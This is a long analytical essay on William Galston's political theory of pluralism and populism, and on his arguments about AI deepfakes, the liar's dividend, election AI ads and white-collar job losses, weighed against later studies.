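# William Galston on AI and the Threat to Liberal Democracy

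## Galston's theory of liberal democracy and populism

William A. Galston is an American political theorist at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, and a columnist for the Wall Street Journal. His best-known argument is that populism endangers liberal democracy because populists refuse to accept that a free society contains many legitimate groups and ways of life. Galston has also written a few pieces on artificial intelligence (AI), including a report on deepfakes (AI-made recordings of real people saying or doing things they never said or did) and a column on the loss of office jobs. His political theory is much older than those pieces, and almost none of it concerns AI.

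He has moved between theory and practical politics for most of his career. He was policy director for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign and served President Bill Clinton as deputy assistant for domestic policy from 1993 to 1995. The American Prospect's review of *Liberal Pluralism* ranked him closer than any other living American theorist to the old role of "philosopher to princes". At the Brookings Institution launch of his latest book, *Anger, Fear, Domination* (2025), Galston said that everything significant he had done in fifty years of publishing served to defend and improve liberal democracy. By this he means majority rule limited by a constitution and by protected individual rights. He uses "liberal" to distinguish this system from a democracy in which the majority can do whatever it wants, not as the opposite of "conservative".

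### Pluralism

Americans usually say that individual rights limit what a majority may do. Galston thinks this answer is right but incomplete, since it does not easily explain why the state should stay out of matters such as a church's choice of clergy. *Liberal Pluralism* (Galston, 2002) offered a fuller theory, which he restated in a sequel three years later.

Galston's theory starts from value pluralism, an idea he took from the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin. In *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism*, he argues that the difference between good and bad is objective, but that there are many goods, which differ in kind and cannot all be ranked on one scale. Someone who gives up a career to care for a parent and someone who keeps the career instead may both have chosen well. If so, no single way of life is best for everyone, and a state that pushes all its citizens towards one is presumptively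 wrong to do so. Galston also argues for what he calls political pluralism, the view that parents, religious bodies, civil associations and the state all have some authority, but none is supreme in every matter. The last part of the theory is "expressive liberty", a presumption that people may live by their own understanding of what gives life meaning, so a state must justify interfering.

Governments may override this presumption to act against tyranny, cruelty, mass starvation and the other great evils. Galston's stock example is that freedom of religion does not cover human sacrifice. Groups may govern themselves illiberally, but Green notes in his review *Liberal Pluralism* that they must give their members a real right to leave.

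Philosophers have doubted whether the first step supports the rest. Arneson, in *Value Pluralism Does Not Support Liberalism*, denies that value pluralism gives any reason for toleration. The fact that two lives cannot be ranked does not obviously settle whether a government may favour one of them. Green identifies a more specific error. Galston reasons that if no value overrides all others, democracy cannot do so either. But his pluralism holds only that *some* values cannot be ranked, and the values that matter for judging political institutions might be ones that can.

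These are real problems for Galston's 2002 book. They do less damage to his later work, because his case against populism needs only a weaker pluralism, the view that a free society contains many legitimate values, groups and ways of life, none of which may represent the whole. One can hold this view without deciding whether Berlin was right about value.

### What populists accept and what they attack

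In the Journal of Democracy article *The Populist Challenge to Liberal Democracy*, Galston (2018) divides liberal democracy into four components. His book *Anti-Pluralism*, published a month earlier, uses the same scheme.

The *republican principle* is that all legitimate power comes from the people. *Democracy* adds equal and inclusive citizenship, and majority rule over the widest possible range of public business. Democracy alone limits the majority only by protecting the freedoms citizens need to influence decisions, such as speech and assembly. It can therefore do terrible things and still be democratic. In Galston's view, the Athenian assembly that condemned Socrates was fully democratic. *Constitutionalism* means a lasting structure of offices and procedures that is harder to change than an ordinary law. It need not reduce government's total power, since a constitution may deny a power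 to the national government and give it to the provinces. *Liberalism* marks off a sphere of private life that no government may enter, however large its majority.

Populists are happy with popular sovereignty and majority rule, but they grow impatient with constitutions when procedures keep the majority from getting its way, and they think even less of legal protection for individuals and minorities. They therefore attack liberal democracy in the name of democracy, as Galston told an audience in New York (transcribed in Carnegie Council's *Anti-Pluralism*, 2018). He used the point to distinguish Viktor Orbán, then prime minister of Hungary, from the Chinese Communist Party. The Party claims to rule on the people's behalf without asking them, while Orbán won elections and used his majorities to change Hungary from within.

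Galston says the more important part of populism is how it defines the people. Some scholars overlook this and see populism as a useful corrective, in which voters try to take back monetary and regulatory policy that elites moved out of their reach. But anyone who believes that the people should rule has to say who the people are. Americans today mean all citizens. John Jay, in the Federalist Papers, meant a nation with common ancestors, one language and one religion, and populists return to a similar definition. Populists on the right tend to define the people by ethnicity and descent, while those on the left define them by class, excluding the rich and powerful. A newer American version defines them by taste, separating country music fans from public radio listeners.

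Galston uses "populism" to mean politics that sets a single, virtuous "people" against a corrupt elite and resists limits on the people's will. He thinks this view of the people is false because wherever there is even partial liberty, people differ in their interests, values and origins, so they have no single will for a leader to represent. He also denies that they are uniformly virtuous.

The danger comes from acting on this picture anyway. If only some citizens belong to the people, the others have no claim to a share in self-government and are no longer equal citizens. If the people are good and the country still does badly, someone must be sabotaging it, so populists look for hidden enemies. Compromise with those enemies looks like dishonour, although a diverse society can hardly make decisions without it. Courts and parliaments seem to be obstacles to the will of a virtuous people.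 Galston traces all of this to anti-pluralism, the denial that those outside the supposed "people" are legitimate members of the political community.

Galston acknowledges that much of this comes from Jan-Werner Müller, a political theorist at Princeton. In *The Populist Danger*, a review of Galston's *Anti-Pluralism*, Müller accepts the analysis but rejects the conclusion that populists are always anti-pluralist but not necessarily anti-democratic. He cannot see what a democracy without pluralism would be, since democracy guarantees that the losers of an election can continue to take part in politics. Galston's article is closer to Müller's view than the book is. In the article, Galston says that shutting people out violates a principle of inclusion "essential to democracy". This seems the better version, since his own definition of democracy includes broad and equal citizenship.

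### Is populism always anti-pluralist?

A more serious objection comes from the left. Warren (2020), in *Two Concepts of Populism*, finds five features in Galston's account: majoritarianism, a complaint that liberalism has class biases, a readiness to override individual rights, belief in a homogeneous and virtuous people, and reliance on a strong leader. Only the last three are anti-pluralist. Warren argues that the People's Party of the 1890s, which gave American populism its name, had the first two without the others. It wanted a progressive income tax, public ownership of the railroads, an eight-hour day and the direct election of senators. It built coalitions between farmers and workers, worked through elections, and backed William Jennings Bryan for tactical reasons rather than out of devotion. Warren says that Galston ignores this case.

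Warren also doubts that left and right populism mirror each other. He borrows a distinction from the journalist John Judis, who argues that all populists set the people against an elite, but right-wing populists also set the people against a third group, such as immigrants, whom they accuse the elite of coddling. Excluding a weak minority from the nation is different from demanding that the rich give up some of their power, yet Galston classifies both as exclusion. The dispute continues in *Competing Populist Manifestos* (Bierema, 2026), which asks whether the two kinds of populism are really alike and whether both have to be anti-pluralist. Bierema tests these claims on the left-wing theorist Chantal Mouffe and the right-wing theorist Patrick Deneen, who both call themselves populists.

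Müller provides a reply in passing when he notes that Jeremy Corbyn, then the leader of Britain's Labour Party, was not an anti-pluralist. By Galston's definition, then, Corbyn was not a populist. The same would be true of the People's Party if Warren's account of its history is right. Galston objects to movements that deny their opponents' legitimacy, and a campaign to tax the rich need not do that. Warren grants that left-wing movements can also be authoritarian and demagogic.

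The reply works, but it makes "populism is always anti-pluralist" a rule for using the word rather than a finding about populists. D'Eramo makes this complaint about Müller's own definition in *They, the People*. He calls it circular because Müller builds exclusion into the definition, and the movements Müller likes then turn out not to qualify. One can still ask of any movement, whatever it calls itself, whether it treats the people who vote against it as full members of the political community. The answer has to come from looking at the movement, not from calling it populist.

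### Where populism comes from, and what to do about it

Galston has changed his mind about the causes of populism. When he first wrote about it in 2013, he thought they were economic. In his account, voters had tacitly agreed to defer to governing elites in exchange for prosperity, and the elites broke the bargain. Competition from developing countries weakened manufacturing, growth moved to a few large cities, and then came the financial crisis. The United States lost 3.3 million manufacturing jobs between 2001 and 2007, a figure Galston admitted to the Carnegie Council audience he had learned only about two years before.

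After 2015, Galston no longer found the economic account sufficient. Germany's decision to admit more than a million refugees set off a backlash well beyond Germany, and he came to think no issue had done more than immigration to spark contemporary populism. Some people resent immigration because of jobs and public services, some because of security, and some because they feel they no longer recognise their own country. Galston also points to a class division based on education. Technological change helped create an elite of graduates, and many people without degrees believe this elite looks down on them. He writes that insult feeds resentment even more than injury does.

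Governments that fail to act make all of it worse. In an April 2016 survey that Galston helped to conduct, 45 percent of Americans agreed that the country needed a leader willing to break the rules to set things right. He told the Carnegie Council audience that it was perhaps no accident that Donald Trump won 46 percent of the vote that autumn. But about a third of Trump's declared supporters did not agree with the statement, so the two groups only partly overlapped. In other surveys Galston cites, support for a leader unchecked by Congress and the courts was no higher than it had been two decades earlier. If support for strongmen did not grow, something else has to explain why populists began to win.

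Müller thinks that any theory of populism needs an account of the media, and that Galston's *Anti-Pluralism* lacks one. He argues that few people experience the contempt of coastal elites at first hand, but many hear about it daily from talk radio and Fox News, which profit from the conflict. By the time a grievance reaches voters, the media have already interpreted it for them.

Galston's remedies follow from his account of the causes. He wants full employment and higher wages, with transport links and internet access to bring small towns back into the national economy. He especially emphasises employment because he says work gives people structure, purpose and social respect as well as an income, and strengthens their trust in institutions. On immigration, he favours a compromise that borrows from Canada, which selects newcomers mainly for their likely economic contribution. He would protect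 the courts and the press without compromise, and reform Congress so that it can act. He also asks liberals to stop treating every populist demand as an assault on democracy. Tariffs, border controls and Brexit are policy disputes, and he thinks putting such questions beyond debate does more damage than debating them would.

Müller complains that nearly everyone could agree to this programme but no one would know how to carry it out. The Nation's *Is Populism What’s Really Threatening Democracy?* argues that liberal governments have long resisted these same policies, and that winning them might take a popular mobilisation that looks rather populist itself.

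### Speech and the dark passions

By 2025 Galston was putting less faith in policy. In *Anger, Fear, Domination*, Galston (2025) argues that liberals have relied too much on reasonable self-interest and forgotten the "dark passions" of anger, humiliation, resentment, fear and the drive to dominate others. Prosperity and good institutions can suppress these passions for a generation, but they remain permanent possibilities of human nature.

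Speech arouses these dark passions. Galston holds that persuasion is the core of politics, and he describes watching his first Trump rally with horror, then realising that he was seeing democratic politics in its purest form, one man moving a multitude with words. In a conversation that October, The UnPopulist's *Taking the Dark Passions Driving Our Wave of Populist Authoritarianism Seriously*, he explained how this works on people who have lost something. American manufacturing lost 5.3 million jobs in the decade after 2000, almost a third of the total, while politicians of both parties talked about other things. Being ignored is a form of disrespect, but each worker could take it as a private misfortune until a speaker told a crowd that they had all suffered the same slight and that he would answer it for them.

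The same power can calm people. Galston's examples are Franklin Roosevelt's 1933 address on fear and Robert Kennedy's improvised speech in Indianapolis on the night of Martin Luther King's murder, after which the city stayed quiet while riots broke out in others. But one peaceful night in one city cannot show that the speech was the reason. Galston acknowledges how much he is relying on leadership. He spent years promoting civic education and has lost some of his confidence in it. He now believes Americans are tired of verbal abuse and would welcome a peacemaker, though he says outright that he cannot prove it.

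### AI in these works

AI is almost absent from this work. The 2018 article never mentions it, and comes closest in the remark about technological change and the educated elite and the proposal to extend internet access. Galston did not bring it up in the Carnegie Council talk either. The publisher's description of *Anti-Pluralism* (2018) mentions economic growth and demographic anxiety, and the description of his 2025 book covers only the passions and political speech.

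The subject did come up at the Brookings Institution launch, when the moderator, Jonathan Rauch, passed on questions about talk radio, social media, algorithms and AI. Rauch observed that the book does not deal with media. Galston answered only about algorithms. He said that companies that design them to intensify whatever their users already feel deserve to be exposed, and that the law should stop them if the constitution allows it. He then warned against "media determinism", the belief that modern communications technology created the problem. As evidence, he said that the dark passions had found an outlet in printed pamphlets, Hitler's radio broadcasts and Vladimir Putin's use of television. Any argument that AI endangers democracy, including Galston's own, has to answer that evidence.

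## Deepfakes and the loss of shared evidence

In January 2020, before that exchange, Brookings published Galston's main piece on AI, *Is Seeing Still Believing?*, a short policy paper about deepfakes and that November's American presidential election. The paper relies on journalists' interviews with computer scientists and on the work of two legal scholars, Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, and it never mentions populism. Galston's own contribution is to explain how a problem in video forensics could become a problem for democratic argument.

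### The argument of 2020

Galston begins by comparing the ability to make deepfakes with the ability to detect them. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, had told the Washington Post that people making synthetic video outnumbered those working on detecting it by 100 to 1. Israeli researchers had just released a face-swapping method that worked on any two people without long training on their faces. Galston thought forgeries might become practically undetectable before the November vote. Even if detectors still worked, they would be slower than the forgers, so a fake could dominate the news for days or weeks. Technology companies would also hesitate to label a video as fake if analysis showed only that it probably was.

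Deepfakes would deprive voters of a kind of evidence they had shared regardless of party. Galston gives three examples. In 2008, someone recorded Barack Obama telling a small gathering that people in hard-hit areas cling to guns and religion. In 2012, someone recorded Mitt Romney telling funders that 47 percent of the population was happy to depend on the government. In 2016, Hillary Clinton called many of Donald Trump's supporters a basket of deplorables. Nobody disputed that these recordings were accurate. Once deepfakes exist, Galston writes, campaign staff have technological grounds for disputing such recordings, and conflicting accounts from guests at a private event could leave a recording's authenticity unsettled.

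Once people know that fakes are common, a politician can gain an advantage by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. Chesney and Citron call this the liar's dividend, and Galston describes it without using the name.

Finally, Galston expects that voters without evidence they can rely on will believe only the politicians and media figures on their own side, making persuasion across party lines even harder than polarisation had already made it. He calls this condition "epistemological anarchy". Galston does not say so in the report, but this condition could be connected with his theory of anti-pluralism, since people who cannot agree on what an opponent said have one more reason to think the opponent illegitimate.

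### Why a denial gains force

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the liar's dividend. Suppose that a politician denies a damaging recording, and that people deny genuine recordings half the time and fake ones always. If 950 of every 1,000 such recordings are genuine, there will be 475 denials of genuine recordings and 50 of fakes, so the probability that the politician's recording is genuine is 475/525, or about 90 percent. If only 600 of every 1,000 are genuine, there will be 300 denials of genuine recordings and 400 of fakes, and the probability falls to about 43 percent, even though the recording and the denial are the same.

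Voters do not know the true share of fakes, so they rely on the share they imagine. A politician can therefore benefit even when fakes are rare, as long as voters think they are common. But the tactic has a limit. If everyone caught on a genuine recording denied it, voters would learn nothing from a denial, and the probability in the second case would go back up to 60 percent. Witnesses or a second camera would also change the figures.

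### Forgers and detectors

Galston was right about the direction of the race between forgers and detectors, though it did not end in 2020. In a companion report for Brookings, Alex Engler explained why forgers have an advantage. A common way to make deepfakes at the time used two neural networks, one producing images and the other trying to tell them from real ones. Anyone who publishes a good detector therefore gives forgers a better second network to train against. When researchers noticed that people in deepfakes blinked oddly, new fakes with normal blinking appeared within months. Engler guessed that the best fakes would defeat all automated detection within a decade.

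For *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) generated 10,800 clips of invented politicians with eight openly available video models and mixed them with 2,632 real clips of speeches, briefings, legislatures and protests. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Published detectors scored between 0.448 and 0.781. They also flagged 10.6 to 15.1 percent of the real footage as fake, although the team had set the detectors' thresholds for a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

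These detectors were trained on general video, and a new one by the same team scored 0.941, so detection can improve. But whoever uploads a clip can also alter it. Changing each pixel by at most one step on a scale of 255 hid nearly every fake from the detectors not built to resist such attacks. The same method, with equally small changes, made four detectors flag nearly every genuine clip as fake. Galston did not anticipate this use, which could let a politician's supporters upload a slightly altered copy of a genuine recording and then cite software that labels it fake.

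### Do false denials work?

The largest body of evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five survey experiments conducted on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most read about it, but in two of the experiments some watched the video instead. In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or a false denial written by the researchers. In the denial, the politician either claimed that nobody can know what is true amid so much misinformation or blamed political opponents.

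Both denials worked against written reports. In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a denial. Against video, the denials failed in three of four tests. In the other, conducted in November 2022, the denial blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for a written report in the same experiment.

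This is awkward for Galston, whose argument is about recordings. Participants doubted written accounts, which politicians could always deny, and mostly kept believing what they saw. Even the effect on written reports is hard to blame on AI. In the remaining experiment, claiming misinformation earned politicians more support than apologising, but not significantly more than a denial that did not mention misinformation. Perhaps lying helps politicians about as much as it always did. Or perhaps such denials have also become more believable, which Schiff and colleagues could not test.

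The experiments also ended before realistic AI video was easy to make. Between the first experiment and the last, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 percent. In a commentary on their results, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) concede that publicity about fakes can itself add to distrust, as the calculation above would suggest.

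In a later experiment, Grohmann, Halle and Appel did find a liar's dividend for video (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after claiming the video was a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 after apologising.

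The comparison exaggerates the benefit of lying, because an apology confirms the offence and no group saw the politician stay silent. Belief that the video was fake accounted for only 0.20 points of the overall 1.22-point difference. Much of the rest may reflect the harm that confessing did to the politician. Even so, people who read the false claim rated the genuine video as more likely to be manipulated, which is the effect Galston feared. The study was small, with mostly young participants who had no stake in American politics, and it needs repeating with a group that sees no response from the politician.

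Outside the laboratory, people have tried dismissing real footage as fake. Cakiroglu and colleagues note that in 2025 the American president called a White House video AI-generated after his own staff had said it was real. Ordinary people can do the same without a politician's help. The American Prospect reported in April 2026 that people had dismissed genuine videos of Alex Pretti confronting immigration officers days before his fatal encounter with them in Minneapolis.

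Dismissing a recording as AI-generated can also fail badly. In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of him was generated by AI. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked replies and found that 91.4 percent expressed distrust of his statement and 1.9 percent expressed belief in it. Many commenters pointed to overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang, which they thought AI could not yet produce. That reasoning gets weaker as the technology improves.

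### Loyalty and persuasion

Mohamed also studied replies to a recording that really was fake, in which Sudan's army chief appeared to discuss an attack on civilians. Of 106 replies, 82.1 percent expressed distrust, but commenters tended to judge the recording by whose side the source was on. Signs of AI made up only about a tenth of the reasons given, while 37 percent concerned the man who had posted the recording. Some commenters even accepted it as real and defended what they thought the general had said.

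This looks like what Galston predicted, but popular comments posted during a civil war are a poor guide to voters in general. The comments also don't show that deepfakes caused the partisanship, since the same people may have judged recordings by their source long before deepfakes existed.

The American experiments fit the prediction less well. In Schiff and colleagues' pooled results, blaming opponents raised a politician's support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the same party and by 0.17 among members of the other party. If voters were retreating into their camps, a false denial should have had little effect on support from the other party. Misleading voters in both parties is bad for accountability, but it is a different problem from partisan deadlock. The denials also did not lower trust in the media compared with silence.

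AI can persuade people by writing political messages, without faking any evidence. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested whether labelling such messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive, and PsyPost reported that the label did not stop people from believing them. This finding counts a little against Galston's expectation that suspicion will make persuasion harder, though changing someone's mind about a policy is easier than getting them to accept damaging evidence about their own candidate.

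### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Galston warned, following Chesney and Citron, that a well-timed forgery could tip an election. There is no good evidence that one has, and the 2020 election passed without the effect he feared. The tools were far better by 2024, when an automated phone call imitating President Biden told New Hampshire voters to wait until November to vote, but the call had limited impact. Regulators reacted quickly. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that February that existing law on automated calls covers cloned voices, and later fined the consultant behind the call $6 million.

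The pattern was similar in Taiwan and India. In interviews for *Generative Propaganda* (2025), people working against propaganda there said they had expected mainly deceptive fakes of candidates and events but had seen relatively few. Much of the political use of AI was humorous, flattering or practical, such as dubbing a politician's speech into other languages.

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the American midterms of November 2026, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies spending of only about $60,000 that year. Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90 percent of the 2026 ads. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks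 political advertising, had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI by mid-October. More than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Spending shows that campaigns think the ads are useful, but it doesn't show that the ads changed any votes. Galston worried about anonymous forgers and Russian disinformation, whereas these ads came from the campaigns and their allies. A New York Times passage in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) describes Republican ads that placed opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. The National Republican Senatorial Committee released a video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reading his old social media posts aloud. He had written the posts but never recorded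 them, and the video was labelled "AI Generated" in tiny letters in one corner. It is hard to say whether a viewer who missed the label learned something false about him.

*Deepfakes and Democracy: A Catch-22?*, a 2025 philosophy paper, tries to explain why deepfakes had affected elections so little by then, even though they could already be convincing. Criminals had imitated a chief executive's voice well enough to get an employee who knew him to transfer money. The paper argues that politics already contains so much spin and lying that voters discount whatever they see, which leaves forgers with little to gain. The catch is that more honest politics would make voters more trusting, and so easier to fool. Deepfakes therefore give us a reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, against making politics more truthful.

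Galston thinks fakes will make voters cynical, but in the paper's account voters were already cynical, and their cynicism protects them from fakes. This is a plausible explanation for why fakes have not swung elections. The paper's warning against reform is weaker because it assumes that people who learn to trust politicians will also become more trusting of videos from strangers. The paper offers no evidence for this and presents it only as a possibility. Voters might instead learn to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. Even if fakes never swing an election, Galston's other worry remains, because politicians can still dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

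### Galston's remedies

Galston thought an outright ban on deepfakes would probably violate the First Amendment and that copyright and defamation law would be of limited use. He also saw little future for a bill in Congress that would have made it a crime to distribute a deepfake without a digital marker and a written notice. Its broad wording threatened satire, and people trying to swing an election would not add the notices.

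Lawmakers have mostly chosen disclosure anyway. More than two dozen American states have laws on election deepfakes, most of which only require political actors to disclose their use of AI. The European Union has required disclosure of deepfakes since August 2026, with an exception for obvious art and satire. The midterm figures seem to support Galston's doubts, but many of the unlabelled ads may have been legal. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the missing disclosures on a patchwork of state laws.

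Galston had more hope for changing Section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Chesney and Citron argued that courts had stretched it into near-total immunity, and that it should protect only companies that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses of their services. Galston found this persuasive, but he acknowledged that existing criminal law does more for victims of stalking or incitement than for the integrity of elections. A platform could take every reasonable step against unlawful material and still leave up a false but legal video of a candidate.

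Galston's own proposal was voluntary. A nonpartisan team of academic and private-sector researchers would run a round-the-clock hotline where candidates could report suspected deepfakes and get a ruling within 24 hours. News outlets and platforms across the political spectrum would pledge to label as false anything the team judged to be a deepfake, and platforms would also remove it. If the team succeeded in 2020, it could become permanent.

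Later experiments suggest that such rulings would only partly repair the damage from a fake. *Beyond Credibility* (2025) describes a test on 802 people in which a deepfake harmed viewers' opinion of a politician even though they rated its credibility as low. PsyPost reported on another study in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe fake videos but did not restore the politicians' reputations. The bad feelings had largely faded by the end of the week, so a fake is most dangerous in the last few days before a vote, when even a 24-hour ruling comes late.

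Fact-checks may do better against false denials. In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues followed a politician's denial with a statement rejecting it, and the small gain in support from the denial disappeared. If that result holds up, the team would be most useful when confirming that a recording is genuine. Galston's pledge commits outlets to act on fakes, but it does not require them to do anything when a politician has lied about a real recording.

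The team would also need people to trust it. Galston says its success depends on support from both parties, which would be hard to get when one side makes nine in ten of the AI ads. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, argues for relying on institutions instead of technology as the backstop against deepfakes, meaning whatever keeps people honest when they report events, as the chance that a recording will contradict them does. In the podcast episode *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (2025), Wilde and his interviewer, Justin Sherman, discuss the long history of fakery in audiovisual media. Their discussion is close to Galston's later warning against media determinism, and it makes the alarm of his 2020 report look overdone.

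The team Galston proposes is partly what Wilde wants, since it is an institution, although its authority would rest on forensic analysis. Both proposals face the objection that a certificate of authenticity is useless if citizens distrust whoever issued it, as Tech Policy Press points out. The institutions that might issue one are losing their standing. In four of the American experiments, only 23 to 33 percent of participants who had seen no denial said they trusted the media.

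Jackson and Woolley (2025) argue in *AI’s Real Dangers for Democracy* that after 2024 attention should move from election fakes to slower dangers. They predict that efforts to replace political communication with AI may weaken representative government, that wealth and power may become so concentrated that only the façade of democracy remains, and that economic trends in media and technology may further weaken the remaining sources of trustworthy information. The danger to information is close to Galston's own worry, but it can arise without forgery. It would also undermine his remedy, because the team would depend on news outlets and platforms to report its findings to voters.

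## Job losses, concentrated power and a new populism

Galston's other argument about AI concerns work. In August 2025 he remarked in passing that AI could disrupt office work as earlier technology had disrupted farming and manufacturing. The remark appeared in *AI Doomsayer* (Galston, 2025), a Wall Street Journal column mostly about fears of human extinction. That November he developed it into a political prediction in another Journal column, *AI and White-Collar Politics* (Galston, 2025).

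### The column of November 2025

Galston thinks the change now under way may be the fastest of its kind in American history. As evidence he cites $360 billion in capital spending by Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon in a year, much of it for AI and data centers. He attributes much of the earlier declines in farming and manufacturing employment to technology. Farming employed about half of American workers in the late nineteenth century but only 1.6 percent by 2023, and manufacturing's share of the workforce fell from about a third in the 1950s to about 8 percent today.

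Each share fell by an average of roughly a third of a percentage point a year over the whole period, slowly enough for many people to finish their careers in the old industry while their children entered another. The losses that matter most to Galston's argument came much faster, with American manufacturing losing 5.7 million jobs between January 2001 and January 2010. He connects those losses with the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, and with Trump's victory in 2016. If AI causes similar losses in office work, disappointed graduates might lead the next revolt. Bhaskar Chakravorti makes a similar prediction about knowledge workers in swing states (*America's coming revolt is in the 'wired belt'*).

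Galston's main example of a political revolt over lost work, the decline in manufacturing jobs, is only partly an example of the effects of technology. In August he had dated the technological disruption of manufacturing to the 1980s, but the losses he cites in his November column come from the 2000s, when Chinese competition was a major cause. About 2.4 million of those jobs were lost after 2007, during the financial crisis and its aftermath.

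Galston discussed AI again in September 2026 on a Brookings podcast, *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them*, but the subject was safety.

### Is AI taking office jobs?

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, published a report on white-collar employment in November 2026. Irwin and Brown (2026) give its main figures in *1m+ missing jobs*. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

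The subtitle of *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* treats AI as the cause, but the researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The dates support their caution, since the decline runs from only five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few employers could have replaced anyone with it. A better sign of AI's influence is that in industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while that share hardly moved across the broader economy.

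RAISE US also has a stake in the answer. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak 2026) lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and Amazon among the organisation's partners. Its chief executive, the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, told Boak that AI could cause enough unemployment to destabilise American democracy.

Other studies disagree with one another. Semafor contrasts a Stanford analysis, which found that early-career jobs in fields exposed to AI fell by 4.8 percent in a year, with a study by the company Ramp, which found that firms that adopted AI grew their workforces by 10.2 percent over two years. The Ramp result is weak evidence about the whole economy, because growing firms may be quicker to adopt AI and may take customers from firms that shrink. The Stanford result is inconclusive too. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, points out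 that unemployment among recent graduates overtook the general rate in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

AI is probably making it harder to start an office career, but nobody has separated its effect from other causes. The losses are still much smaller than those in manufacturing, which Galston uses as a comparison. White-collar employment fell by 700,000, or about 2 percent, in three and a half years, whereas manufacturing lost about a third of its jobs in nine years.

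Job losses may get much worse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has predicted unemployment of 10 to 20 percent within five years. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected about 5 percent, and only 6 percent in 2030 if AI progressed rapidly. AI has advanced a good deal since the survey, but much of their disagreement was about how very capable AI would affect the economy, which faster progress alone doesn't resolve.

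It is also unclear whether graduates would lose the most. In *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect more than 70 percent of declining employment to be in the lower-paid two fifths of the wage distribution, mainly in office support, retail and transport. Payroll clerks and law graduates could both lose out to AI but have little else in common politically.

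### Do lost jobs change votes?

Manufacturing job losses do seem to have changed how Americans vote. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues (2020) compared American localities whose industries faced more and less competition from China. A local industry can decline for reasons unrelated to China, so they used Chinese exports to other rich countries to isolate the growth in imports that came from changes within China. Counties with more exposure moved towards Republican presidential candidates between 2000 and 2016. In a companion note, the same economists calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and so the presidency, if Chinese import penetration had grown half as much.

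Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political Machinery*, asked the same question about industrial robots, which are closer to Galston's subject. They found more support for Trump in places where robots had spread further, after allowing for trade. They, too, calculated that those three states would have gone to Clinton if exposure to robots had stopped growing shortly before the election.

These results support the link between factory job losses and Trump's 2016 victory, but they don't show that the losses were the main reason he won. He won each of the three states by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that swayed a few voters could have decided the election.

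*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* offers a rougher guide to the political effects. Recent estimates suggest that when unemployment rises by one percentage point, the party holding the presidency loses about one point of the vote. The American labour force is around 170 million people, so even if each of the 1.5 million missing jobs meant one more unemployed person, unemployment would rise by about 0.9 points and the governing party would lose a little under a point. That could decide a close election, but it would not be an upheaval. The essay predicts a real backlash only if unemployment rises by at least two points and the public blames AI, and it describes that threshold as a guess.

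The estimate may also be a poor guide to AI. It comes mostly from recessions, when output and employment fall together, whereas AI could put people out of work while the economy booms. Voters might resent a boom that excludes them more than a recession that hurts nearly everyone, or they might forgive a government that can afford to compensate them, and there is little past experience to suggest which is more likely.

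The political effect of job losses also depends on where they happen. Chinese competition hit factory towns in states that either party could win. According to the essay, five states account for about half of American use of Anthropic's Claude models, though they have 38 percent of the working-age population. If the losses fall mainly on graduates in large Democratic cities, they may change few election results. But voters also judge the economy by what happens to people like themselves, and a parent with a secure job may switch parties because a daughter with a degree can't find work.

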